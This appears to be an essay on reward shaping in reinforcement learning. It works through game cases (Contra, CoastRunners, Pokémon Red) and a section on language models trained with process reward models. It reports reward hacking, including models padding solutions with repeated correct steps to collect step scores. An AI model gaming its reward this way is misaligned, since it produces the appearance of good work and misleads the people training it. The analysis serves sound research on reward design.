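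The score is a whole number, so any kill that scores adds at least 1 to kaihe's reward, which cancels 20 steps of the idle penalty. One kill per second, at one point each, has a discounted value of about 7, or 3 after the idle penalty. Repeated kills are a weak incentive compared with running forward, but they create a cycle of positive reward on a level where the distance term creates none.

Level 2 has no such cycle. According to *Contra analysis*, random soldiers do not appear in the base levels. Each room instead repeats a fixed sequence of enemies seven times and then stops, after which the targets on the wall start shooting. This limits the score from kills in every room, so the score term is safer in Level 2, even though the distance term failed there.

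### Damage to a boss

If the boss's health goes from h to h′, a reward of 1 per hit equals h − h′, which is the change in the potential Φ = −h. As long as the health never rises, the agent can earn each point only once, so the total for the level 1 boss is at most about 64.

This reward differs from a potential-based one by −(1 − γ)h′ per step. With the boss at full health and γ = 0.99, the difference is a penalty of about 0.64 per step, which shrinks as the boss weakens. The penalty encourages the agent to finish the fight quickly, which is usually desirable.

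The limit disappears if health can rise without a matching penalty. Rewarding only drops in the boss's health is like rewarding only forward movement. Refilling the health, like stepping back, carries no penalty and lets the player earn the same reward again. This can happen in Contra because enemies share memory slots and some of them keep reappearing. The hit event in *9. Fixed Anchor for Save and Load* excludes the rocks of level 3 for this reason, but it still counts the random soldiers. A player who stands still on level 1 can therefore keep scoring hits on them indefinitely.

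The starting health can also depend on what the player did earlier. Tomorrow Corporation gives the health of the level 6 boss as 64 with the default gun and 88 with the Spread Gun, so an agent that arrives with the Spread Gun can earn 24 more points from hits. A potential-based term would subtract 64 or 88 when the boss appeared, which would remove this advantage. Here, the extra reward happens to encourage a good choice of weapon.

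A loop test does not catch errors at the end of an episode. Suppose a win is worth 100, each hit is worth 1, the boss takes 64 hits and there is no discounting. Two policies might do as follows:

| | Reckless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 50% | 55% |
| Hits landed in a loss | 40 | 10 |
| Average reward for winning | 50 | 55 |
| Average reward for hits | 52 | 39.7 |
| Total | 102 | 94.7 |

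The careful policy wins more often, but the reckless one has the higher return because it keeps the reward for hits in the fights it loses. The potential-based version would avoid this by subtracting 64 at the start and adding the boss's remaining health at the end, so both policies get a shaping total of zero. The log shows no sign of this problem on level 1, where agents reached the same win rate with and without the hit reward.

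### Penalties for time, idling and death

A fixed penalty on every step is potential-based, except at the end of the episode. With a constant potential of 5 and γ at 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 per step. On the last step, the potential must drop to zero, so the shaping reward should be −5. An ordinary time penalty omits this final −5, so the agent can avoid up to 5 in discounted penalties by ending the episode early. This is what the designer wants if reaching the flag is the only way to end the episode. If the character can also die, dying avoids as much penalty as reaching the flag at the same step, so the other rewards have to make the agent prefer the flag.

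An agent can't gain reward from kaihe's idle penalty by moving in a loop, but it loses reward for waiting even where the level requires it, as in the rooms of level 2. The penalty is also easy to avoid. If the idle count restarts each time the agent reaches a new furthest position, as seems likely, an agent that advances one pixel every 20 steps is never penalized. Over a full episode of 4,000 steps, it would advance only 200 pixels, less than one screen, and could spend the rest of its time shooting soldiers.

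A designer adds a penalty for dying to change which policy is best. Potential-based rewards can't change that, so a penalty that works as intended isn't potential-based. It belongs in the task reward, and the designer sets its size by deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose an agent on its last life faces the boss, with a reward of 100 for winning and −20 for dying. Ignoring discounting and the other reward terms, fighting has an expected reward of 100p − 20(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. This is positive only if p is above one in six. An agent whose chance starts out lower does better by avoiding the boss, but then it gets little practice at fighting it.

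kaihe's later event system, which scores a random search, charges 5,000 for dying and pays 100 for completing a level. By the same calculation, an agent should fight only if its chance of winning is above 98%. The search can return to a saved position after a death, so it can afford such a penalty. A learning agent with these weights might never attempt the fight.

The same event list gives 10 for collecting the Spread Gun and subtracts 200 for losing it, so picking it up and losing it again gives a net reward of −190. Other weapons give 10 when the player collects them and carry no penalty when the player swaps them for something else, which makes this another forward-only reward, applied to equipment instead of position. Switching from the machine gun to the laser and back therefore earns 20, and the player can repeat this for as long as the level supplies weapons.

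### Bonuses for speed and for being far along

*Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (Bhonker, Rozenberg and Hubara, 2016) tested two shaping terms on Super Nintendo games. Its agents used DQN, which learns action values with a neural network and explores by sometimes acting at random.

In F-Zero, a racing game, the score rises only when the car completes a lap, which can take 30 seconds, or more than 450 actions. DQN did no better than random play with this reward. Bhonker and colleagues then added the car's speed, as displayed on the screen, to the reward. The agents learned to finish in first place after a short training period.

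A reward for speed is not a difference in potential between two states, and it fails the loop test on any circuit. Speed added up over time gives the distance driven, so without discounting, a lap earns the same reward whether it takes 30 seconds or 60. Driving in small circles also earns reward if the car can keep its speed up. The reward stops when the car crosses the final line. With γ at 0.99, a car at constant speed gives up 99 steps' worth of reward by finishing, or nearly seven seconds of driving. If the points for the last lap are worth less than that, the optimal policy is to keep driving without finishing.

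The agents still won their races, which suggests that a reward can fail the test without stopping agents from learning to win. The final lap may have been worth enough reward to make them finish, or a high speed may have been hard to hold anywhere except along the track.

Replacing speed with signed progress along the track would remove the net reward for driving back and forth, but not for completing laps. The rewards for a small movement and its reversal sum to zero, while the rewards for a whole lap sum to the length of the track. Jenner and colleagues mention the same complication in vector calculus, where zero curl does not guarantee a potential if the region has certain kinds of holes. A potential equal to the number of completed laps times the track length, plus the distance along the current lap, solves this because finishing a lap then puts the car in a new state.

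The second game was a Super Mario title. DQN reached the end of the level without shaping, because coins and enemies tend to appear to Mario's right, but it took much longer to train than on other games. Bhonker and colleagues added a bonus that depended on Mario's position, and training time fell significantly.

Their description fits two different rewards. If the bonus was for the change in position, the earlier analysis of the signed change applies. If it was for the position itself on every step, standing still at pixel 3,000 would give as much reward in one step as the change-based bonus gives for the whole run there. With γ at 0.99, stopping just short of the exit would then be worth about 100 times as much as getting there. Both rewards favor moving right and could shorten training on a level where the agent already reaches the end, so the reported results don't show which one they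 used.

The table shows each term as designers usually write it. A term marked "nearly" differs from potential-based shaping by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) per step and in its treatment of the final state.

| Term | Potential-based? | State it depends on | Where a positive cycle can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change in position | Nearly | Position | Nowhere, unless the code caps changes |
| Forward-only change | Nearly, if the variable can't fall | Position | Wherever the variable can fall |
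| Running maximum | Nearly | Position and record | Nowhere within an episode |
| Rise in score | Nearly, but with no useful limit | Score so far | Wherever scoring events keep coming |
| Falls in boss health | Nearly, while health only falls | Boss's health | Wherever health refills or enemies reuse the slot |
| Flat time penalty | Yes, except at the end | None | Nowhere |
| Idle penalty | No | Record and idle count | Nowhere, but waiting costs reward |
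| Death penalty | No, by design | Lives | Nowhere |
| Speed | No | Speed | Any circuit |
| Position, paid on every step | No | Position | Standing still |

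## Cases in which shaping changed what the agent learned

The agents in the cases below learned something their designers did not want, unlike the F-Zero agents, which won races despite a flawed speed reward. In some cases the reward had changed which policy was optimal, so the unwanted policy earned the highest return and better learning would not have helped. In others the optimal policy was still a good one, but the agent learned a worse one.

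### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a block

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. This account comes from their own description, as quoted in Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

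Klassen reproduces the problem on a row of squares where each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. A potential-based term would remove this gain.

Circling was less clearly the best policy for the real bicycle. A rider who heads straight for the goal earns the extra reward at every step, while a rider going in circles earns it for only about half of each lap. If the goal is far away and later rewards count for less, riding straight earns more, just as running right earned more than pacing in Contra. The best policy might then be to ride almost to the goal and circle there. An agent that circles at the start has probably settled on a policy that is poor even under the shaped reward, perhaps because it has not yet learned to ride straight without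 falling. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task.

Ng, Harada and Russell repeat a similar story about a soccer robot, which they heard from David Andre and Astro Teller. Because possession matters in soccer, the robot received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The story is second-hand and has no figures, but if every touch earns a reward and touches are unlimited, the optimal behavior can easily change from playing soccer to vibrating. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* attributes well-known shaping bugs like these to terms that are not potential-based.

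A reward can also fail without any loop. In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. In the usual retelling, the arm earned a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. If the blocks are the same size, a flipped block's bottom face is as high as a stacked block's. Flipping is quicker, so with discounting it replaces stacking as the optimal policy under this reward.

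### CoastRunners and the game's own score

OpenAI used the boat-racing game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark, with the game's score as the reward and no added shaping term, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the goal, as most people understand it, as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

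The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI reports that this score is higher than anyone can get by completing the course normally, so an agent that had learned to race well would have had a lower return.

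Potential-based shaping could not have fixed this, because it would have preserved the optimal policies of a reward that was already wrong. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate some episodes, or inferring from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. These proposals were untested, and OpenAI warned that a reward inferred from other games could also be wrong.

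### A creature in storage

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy role-playing game, the player explores towns and caves while catching creatures and training them for battles. The creatures the player carries are called the party, and each has a level that rises with experience. Peter Whidden trained agents on the game and presented the results in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which has a chapter on the reward for levels and another on what went wrong with it. The details below come from two articles about the video.

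According to GamesRadar+'s *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden rewarded the agent for the total level of its party, to encourage it to catch creatures and win battles. Pokémon Centers heal the party, but they also have a computer for storing creatures. When the agent stored some of its creatures there, the party's total level dropped and the agent lost a large amount of reward at once. It then avoided Pokémon Centers altogether and stopped healing its party, until Whidden changed the reward again.

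Suppose the party has levels 12, 8 and 5, and each level is worth one point. Storing the level-8 creature lowers the total from 25 to 17, so the agent loses 8 points. It gets them back when it takes the creature out again. Healing doesn't change levels, so an agent that visits the Center without using the computer loses no points.

Avoiding the building was therefore not the best policy under this reward. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden's explanation that one event with an extreme reward can have a lasting effect, and that a single loss was enough to keep the agent away in all later games. This fits a failure of learning, because an agent that stays away never finds out that most visits are harmless and so cannot correct its estimate of a visit's value.

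Ignoring every fall in the total would make this a forward-only reward, and the agent could earn 8 points each time it took the creature out again. Rewarding only new highs in the total would avoid both problems.

### Healing for profit

Whidden was also part of the team behind a more controlled study of the same game. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on roughly the first fifth of the story, up to the end of Cerulean City, where the second gym is. They skipped the opening errands because these require backtracking, much as the designers of the Sonic benchmark left out levels that did not suit their reward. The discount factor was 0.997, and the reward had four parts:

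- 2 points for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in a quest.
- 0.005 for each map coordinate the agent had not yet visited in the episode.
- 2.5 times the fraction of health restored, added up over the party.
- 0.5 per level in the party, falling to 0.125 for each level above a total of 22.

Pleines and colleagues removed individual reward terms and trained five agents for each setting. The healing term caused the clearest problem. It was meant to encourage using potions and Pokémon Centers, but it gives a reward when health rises and no penalty when it falls. An agent therefore earns 2.5 points when a creature loses all its health and regains it, which is more than it earns for completing an event.

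Agents that started with Bulbasaur, one of three possible first creatures, exploited the reward for regaining health. They fought wild Zubats, which drain their opponent's health, and had Bulbasaur use a move that drained it back. These battles were almost endless, and each recovery earned a reward. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent healed it at a Pokémon Center for another reward.

The table compares agents trained with and without the healing term. The Squirtle rows are the study's baseline.

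| First creature | Healing reward | Heals per episode | Reached Cerulean City | Completed Bill's quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | Yes | 12.8 | 85% | 11% |
| Squirtle | No | 1.5 | 91% | 0% |
| Charmander | Yes | 25.9 | 53% | 17% |
| Charmander | No | 2.7 | 88% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 399.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No | 8.7 | 26% | 0% |

If each of Bulbasaur's 399 heals restored only a tenth of its health, the heals would be worth about 100 points in total, as much as 50 completed events. None of these agents reached Cerulean City, though 95% of their episodes got past the first gym.

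With each of the three creatures, more agents reached Cerulean City without the term, but none completed Bill's quest, which opens the way to the next city. The agents also stopped using Pokémon Centers. With Squirtle, visits fell from 19 per episode to almost none. Using a Center also makes it the place where the player restarts after the whole party faints. Because these agents skipped the Centers, they had to walk back from the first town each time they fainted, which happened eight to ten times per episode.

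It is less clear than in CoastRunners whether the optimum moved. The reward permits farming because it doesn't penalize lost health, but Squirtle agents usually avoided it. At least one of the five Charmander runs farmed wild battles near the first town, where the player's mother heals the party for free, while others did not. The Charmander runs had the same reward and starting creature, so they can't all have found the best policy if they ended up so far apart. Comparing their total training rewards would show which ones settled on a poorer policy.

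### Exploring, levelling and choosing too soon

The reward for new coordinates in the same study also had side effects. Without it, the agent visited only 35 coordinates on average and reached no milestones. With the reward ten times larger, the agent visited 3,284 but beat the first gym in only 4% of episodes. The increase reduced the relative value of an event from 400 new coordinates to 40, so the agent had much less reason to stop exploring and fight.

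Episode length also mattered. In the main experiments, an agent started with 10,240 steps and gained 2,048 more for every event. When Pleines and colleagues instead gave it a fixed 81,920 steps, the agent with the larger exploration reward did reach Cerulean City. The shaping term helped it get further, but the agent still avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking.

Removing the reward for the party's total level gave the best result in the study, an average of 4.6 milestones out of 7, against 4.2 for the baseline. With only five runs, which varied widely, that gap could be chance. The effect on behaviour was clearer. The strongest creature reached level 27 with or without the reward, because the compulsory battles gave it enough experience. But without the reward, the agent carried 1.6 creatures on average instead of 3.5 and often ran from wild ones. Pleines and colleagues expect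 this to hurt later in the game, so the reward might be useful over the whole game even though it seemed useless in the first fifth of the story, the part they tested.

In another experiment, the agent could choose its first creature. It always took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against Brock, the leader of the first gym. This was because of the room's layout, in which reaching Squirtle takes one more action than reaching Charmander, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more.

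Choosing a creature completes an event worth 2 points. With a discount factor of 0.997, receiving those points one step later reduces their value by 0.006. Beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps on average, and 2 points that far away are worth about 0.0002 at the moment of choice. Considering only these two rewards, Charmander is the better choice under the discounted return. The early reward and the short horizon changed which choice was optimal, so more training would not have changed the agent's preference.

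The event reward also gave the same 2 points for optional and compulsory events. Agents often skipped Misty, the second gym leader, whose water creatures are hard to beat, and went on towards the next city. The game allows this, so the agents were not exploiting an error. The reward understated how much the agents' designers valued the badge.

### Penalties against going in circles

*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) covers a much smaller part of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, walking to the tall grass and winning the first battle. In early experiments, the agent paced between two tiles because it received a small reward for moving. Some other failures had nothing to do with the reward. For example, the first press of a direction button only turns the character and the second moves it, so an agent that pressed once per action could spin on the spot.

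The published reward includes 0.2 times the distance moved per step. Leaving the house earns 10 for changing maps and 5 for entering a map for the first time in the episode, but it ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that paces one tile per step earns the same 15 points in about 78 steps and can then continue, so without a penalty, the best policy in a long episode is to stay indoors and pace.

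Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for three signs of a loop. The agent lost reward when it visited a tile more than three times, with a larger loss after five visits. It also lost reward for repeating a pattern of buttons and for repeatedly returning to the same small area. They counted an episode as a loop episode if the agent visited one position more than 10 times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. Loop episodes fell from 41.2% of the 1,000 episodes measured before the change to 4.7% of the 1,000 measured after it.

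This shows that the penalties changed the agent's behaviour, but the measure counts almost exactly what the penalties punish. An agent could avoid both the penalty and the count by wandering in a wider circle. Success at the tasks would be better evidence, but Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates for agents without the penalties. With the penalties, the agent left the house in about 65% of episodes after 150,000 steps and reached the grass in about 60% after 500,000.

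The penalties may not have made the intended behavior optimal either. Most are between 0.02 and 0.2, so the largest of these cancels the 0.2 reward for moving one tile. But the agent also gets 1 point for moving to a new tile, and a separate 0.5 for visiting a position for the first time. If the 1 point applies to every change of tile, a pacing agent earns 1.2 per step, which is still positive after three penalties of 0.2. In that case, the agents stopped pacing even though it still earned a net reward, and they might start again with longer training.

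Mudireddy and Patibandla made the penalties about ten times smaller because larger ones outweighed the positive rewards and made training collapse. They also penalised pressing the same button more than three times in a row and removed the Start and Select buttons. Movement rose from 27.2% of actions to 68.2%. But players get through Pokémon Red's long stretches of dialogue by pressing A repeatedly, and in testing a person sometimes had to advance the text. The penalty for repeated presses may be part of the reason, since it punishes the agent for something the game requires, as kaihe's idle penalty did on level 2 of Contra.

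One of their changes gave the agent an image marking the tiles it had already visited, so it could see which tiles would still earn the first-visit bonus. The reward itself stayed the same. Over 300,000 steps for each version, the average number of different positions per episode rose from 34.2 to 48.1. This suggests that the agent had been exploring less because it couldn't tell which tiles would still earn a reward.

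### Step scores for language models

The same thing can happen when language models are trained on mathematics problems. The task reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives no feedback on the reasoning steps, so developers sometimes add scores from a process reward model, a second model that rates each step.

Suppose each sound step scores 0.9 and the shaping reward is the sum of the scores. A correct solution in 5 steps earns 4.5 for the steps and 1 for the answer, a total of 5.5. A wrong solution that pads the same reasoning to 20 steps by restating true things earns 18. The highest reward now comes from writing more steps instead of solving the problem, just as a reward for every touch of the ball favours vibrating next to it over playing.

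In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with a score for each step learned to collect high scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Some ended up worse at the problems than models trained only on whether the answer was right. Gao and colleagues proposed two changes that limit the total score. One clips each step's score so that additional good steps earn nothing, and the other replaces the scores with the differences between neighbouring steps' scores.

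Rewarding the change in score between steps works here for the same reason as potential-based shaping. If successive steps score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the two rises add up to 0.4. Repeating the last step any number of times leaves the score at 0.9 and adds no reward. But the model keeps the 0.4 at the end, whereas potential-based shaping would cancel it by setting the final potential to zero. A convincing wrong answer can therefore still earn more than an unconvincing one. The model still has an incentive to get high scores from the scoring model, but this incentive no longer grows with the length of the answer.

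Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, score a solution by its weakest step instead of by the sum of its step scores, so adding a step can never raise the score. In their experiments, training with summed scores collapsed almost from the start. With the weakest-step rule, models reached about the same accuracy as models rewarded for checked answers, using roughly 30% as many training steps.

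## What the guarantee leaves open when the environment changes

Potential-based shaping seems to offer a way out of the trouble with new levels. The argument has four premises:

1. A potential-based term leaves the optimal policy unchanged on every level.
2. Training finds an optimal policy, or one close to it.
3. The shaping term in the code is still potential-based on the new level.
4. The task reward still describes success there.

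If all four statements hold, a change of level cannot do harm. But the theorem proves only the one about optimal policies, and each of the other three can fail even if the rest hold.

### What the theorem covers

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, even the bad ones, for any transition function. This is more than a designer needs, and it means the guarantee still holds when the layout changes.

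The guarantee holds even when the potential is completely wrong for the new level, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep revising its potential during training. But a wrong potential can still change how long the agent takes to find the optimal policy.

### A potential that rises in the wrong direction

Take the four-square corridor again, with potentials of 2, 4 and 6 on squares 0, 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. On the new level, a wall replaces the flag on the right, and a flag worth 10 stands just to the left of square 0. The character starts on square 2 and has to go left three times. The developer has kept the old potential, which gives these shaping rewards:

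| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Push against the wall on square 2 | 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 |
| 0 to flag | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Suppose the agent uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 1, starts with all estimates at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If two actions tie, it goes left. Every choice in its first run is a tie, so it goes left each time and finishes in only three moves. But the run leaves it with negative estimates for two of the three correct moves.

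On the second run, the agent pushes against the wall five times, then goes back and forth between squares 1 and 2, with more pushing in between. It reaches the flag on its 28th move. The third run takes five moves and every later run takes three, so the agent finds the optimal policy, which is consistent with the theorem. An agent without shaping that had the same lucky first run would need three moves on its second run, or seven on average if it broke ties at random.

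The example also uses a learning rate of 1, at which the agent learns as fast as possible. Since shaping is equivalent to a set of starting values, each push against the wall lowers the value of pushing by 10% in this example. With a learning rate of 0.1, each push would lower that value by only 1%, and if the discount factor were also 0.99, by only 0.1%. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal at all.

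This can happen even when just part of a level runs backwards. In Labyrinth Zone, a position potential points the wrong way for only 20 to 30 seconds, but the agent has to get through that stretch to finish.

On level 2 of Contra, the potential would instead be constant within each room. If Φ is 0.1 times the scroll position, it is 25.6 everywhere in the room where the scroll position is 256. With γ at 0.99, every step that stays in that room gets a shaping reward of −0.256, whether the agent shoots the core or runs into a wall. Entering the next room gives about 25.1. The guarantee still holds, but within the room the shaping reward is the same for actions that help open the door and actions that don't.

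These failures are hard to avoid with one potential for a whole game. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out that the ideal potential is the task's own optimal value function, so no single potential is best for every task. They learn a general potential from many related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts, and adapt it to each new task. Their method requires all the tasks to share the same set of states.

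A hand-written potential can carry over to a changed environment if the thing it measures keeps its meaning. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (Kliem and Dasgupta, 2023) uses potential-based terms for events in a capture-the-flag game between two simulated boats, and reports faster training and good play against opponents of different skill. The opponents changed but the rectangular field did not, so this is much easier than transfer to a new layout.

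### Agents that stop short of the optimum

The theorem compares policies but doesn't establish which one a neural network will have learned when training stops. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested shaping on a difficult control problem. They used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run and turn at commanded speeds by moving ten leg joints.

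The baseline reward depended mainly on how well the robot followed its commands. Jeon and colleagues added three terms to it, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres and a symmetrical leg position. In the direct version, the robot received each term R(s) at every step. In the potential-based version, R served as the potential, so the robot received reward only for increasing R. Jeon and colleagues ran each version ten times, and the baseline reward alone ten times.

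All three versions reached similar baseline returns. Potential-based shaping was only slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95 against 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline. It was also easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of a single term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, potential-based shaping was far less sensitive to the change than direct shaping. With large direct weights, the robot ran less well in order to satisfy the extra term, for example by holding its body upright.

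The robots trained on the baseline alone ran with their legs turned inwards, which probably kept them stable early in training, and their runs often ended early during fast turns. Both kinds of shaping prevented this gait. If training always found an optimal policy, a term that leaves the optimum unchanged should not have improved the gait, so the shaping seems to have affected which policy training reached. A misleading potential could presumably steer training towards a worse policy in the same way.

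The benchmark does not test the exact theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term. They found that including it could make learning unstable. With γ at 0.99, their version equals correct shaping plus a hundredth of R(s′) at every step. They also did not test the trained robots in a new environment. Tolerance for a badly chosen weight would help on a level where a variable changes its scale, but it is little evidence of what happens on a level where the variable points the wrong way.

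The small gain in speed fits a theoretical result in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) about policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. These methods make an action more likely if it leads to a higher return than the alternatives in the same state. Potential-based shaping lowers the return of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it leaves the expected update unchanged, though it can make individual updates noisier. In practice, PPO also relies on learned value estimates and short stretches of play (24 steps in the humanoid benchmark), so shaping may still help by compensating for poor estimates.

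*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) suggests something similar for agents that explore by sometimes acting at random. It measures how hard a task is to explore using only the returns of whole policies, and shaping does not change how policies rank by return. The paper acknowledges that this may seem surprising, because potential-based shaping has worked well in experiments.

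Even a perfect potential can fail to help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning converged quickly when its estimates started at 0, but it did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

The reason lies in the first update. A move towards higher potential should raise the agent's estimate for that move, so that the agent repeats it. This happens only if

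r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀

where r is the ordinary reward for a step and Q₀ is the starting estimate. Müller and Kudenko correct a mismatch by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones, which adds b to every reward except the last. The right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

This correction causes a problem at the end of the episode. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the estimates start at zero and γ is 0.95. Then b is 1, and the correction lowers every potential by 20. Because the final potential must stay at zero, ending the episode earns an extra 20, even if it ends only because time ran out. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, some runs with these settings learned very quickly. Others kept returning to a square where the time limit had ended an earlier episode, and did not converge within 250,000 steps.

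The correction also worked with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step. Of the values of b that Müller and Kudenko tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts.

A new level can undo this tuning. For example, kaihe's idle penalty would apply to almost every step in a room on level 2 of Contra, so the right value of b would change. An agent that keeps its network from level 1 also starts level 2 with its old estimates. These calculations are for agents that learn action values, so they do not apply directly to kaihe's PPO agents. But those agents also failed to learn level 2 with a reward that tracked progress.

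### Rewards with the old level built in

The formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) uses the state that the character actually reaches, so code that reads the console's memory before and after each move can calculate it correctly on any level. A reward that depends only on the current state and the action relies on assumptions about where each action leads, which may be wrong on a new level.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain the problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let T(s, a) be the state that action a leads to from state s. On the original level, this reward is correctly shaped:

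r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

If taking action a in state s leads to T′(s, a) on a new level instead of T(s, a), the shaping reward is off by γ[Φ(T(s, a)) − Φ(T′(s, a))] and is generally no longer potential-based.

In the original four-square corridor, pressing right on square 1 led to square 2 and earned 1.4. Suppose a designer stores such amounts in a table, with one entry for each square and button. On a new level, a wall separates squares 1 and 2, and the flag is to the left of square 0. Pressing right on square 1 now leaves the character where it is, which should earn 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, but the table still gives 1.4.

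| Policy from square 1 | Return with the old table | Return with correct shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Push right forever | 14 | −4 |
| Walk left to the flag | 6.62 | 5 |

With the old table, the optimal policy is to push against the wall. A designer who rewards the agent for pressing right, instead of for moving right, makes a similar mistake.

The problem is harder to spot in a learned reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recordings of an expert. With recordings from only one environment, this method generally cannot distinguish the true reward from a shaped version, because both lead to the same optimal behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore split the learned reward into g(s), which depends only on the state, and a shaping part γh(s′) − h(s). They use only g in a new environment.

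The first test of this used small random environments with 16 states and four actions. After the transitions changed, an agent trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, but one trained on a learned reward that also depended on the action did only slightly better than random.

In a second test, a point had to get around a wall in a maze. The gap was on the left during training and on the right in the test. The state-only version of the method was the only one that consistently reached the goal. The learned rewards that depended on actions favoured the old route, which was now blocked.

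In their hardest test, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the changed robot learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, well below the 315.5 of a robot trained on the true reward. A robot that kept a policy copied from the expert scored −58.8 and did not move forward.

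Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward transfers to any dynamics if the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment meets a condition on how its states connect. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, try to avoid the state-only restriction by learning a compressed description of states and actions that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward learned in a simulated moon-landing game still mostly worked after the researchers added wind, although some landings failed.

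### Why learned rewards come with no guarantee of transfer

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies another way for a learned reward to depend on the old environment. If an action can lead to several states, only the average reward over those outcomes affects the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected return. A learning method can therefore move reward from one outcome to another, while keeping the average the same, without affecting the agent's behaviour until the probabilities of those outcomes change.

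Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where pressing right moves the character right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. For example, one reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so it is impossible to tell them apart from recordings of an expert on this grid. If the grid stops being slippery, pressing right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

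Skalse and colleagues prove that where the transitions have changed, an action's average reward can become any number. Skalse and Abate add that a slight change to the transitions in a single state is enough to rule out a general guarantee. These are worst cases, and the robot with two working legs shows that a learned reward can still be useful. A developer who inferred a reward from recordings of level 1 would not know which part of it was shaping, an ambiguity that a designer avoids by writing the potential by hand.

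*Robust Successor Features* (2026) observes that research on transfer between rewards typically assumes fixed transitions, while research on robustness to new transitions typically assumes a fixed reward. A new game level can break both assumptions, because the layout changes and the meaning of a memory variable may change.

### A task reward that no longer describes success

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the task reward even if that reward is wrong, as in CoastRunners. Suppose a developer gives a bonus of 100 when the scroll position reaches 3,072, where the boss screen begins on level 1 of Contra. On level 2, the five ordinary rooms raise the scroll position by only 1,280, so no policy can earn the bonus. If the bonus is the only task reward, every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Adding the shaping term doesn't change this, so a policy that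 beats the level is still no better than one that stands still.

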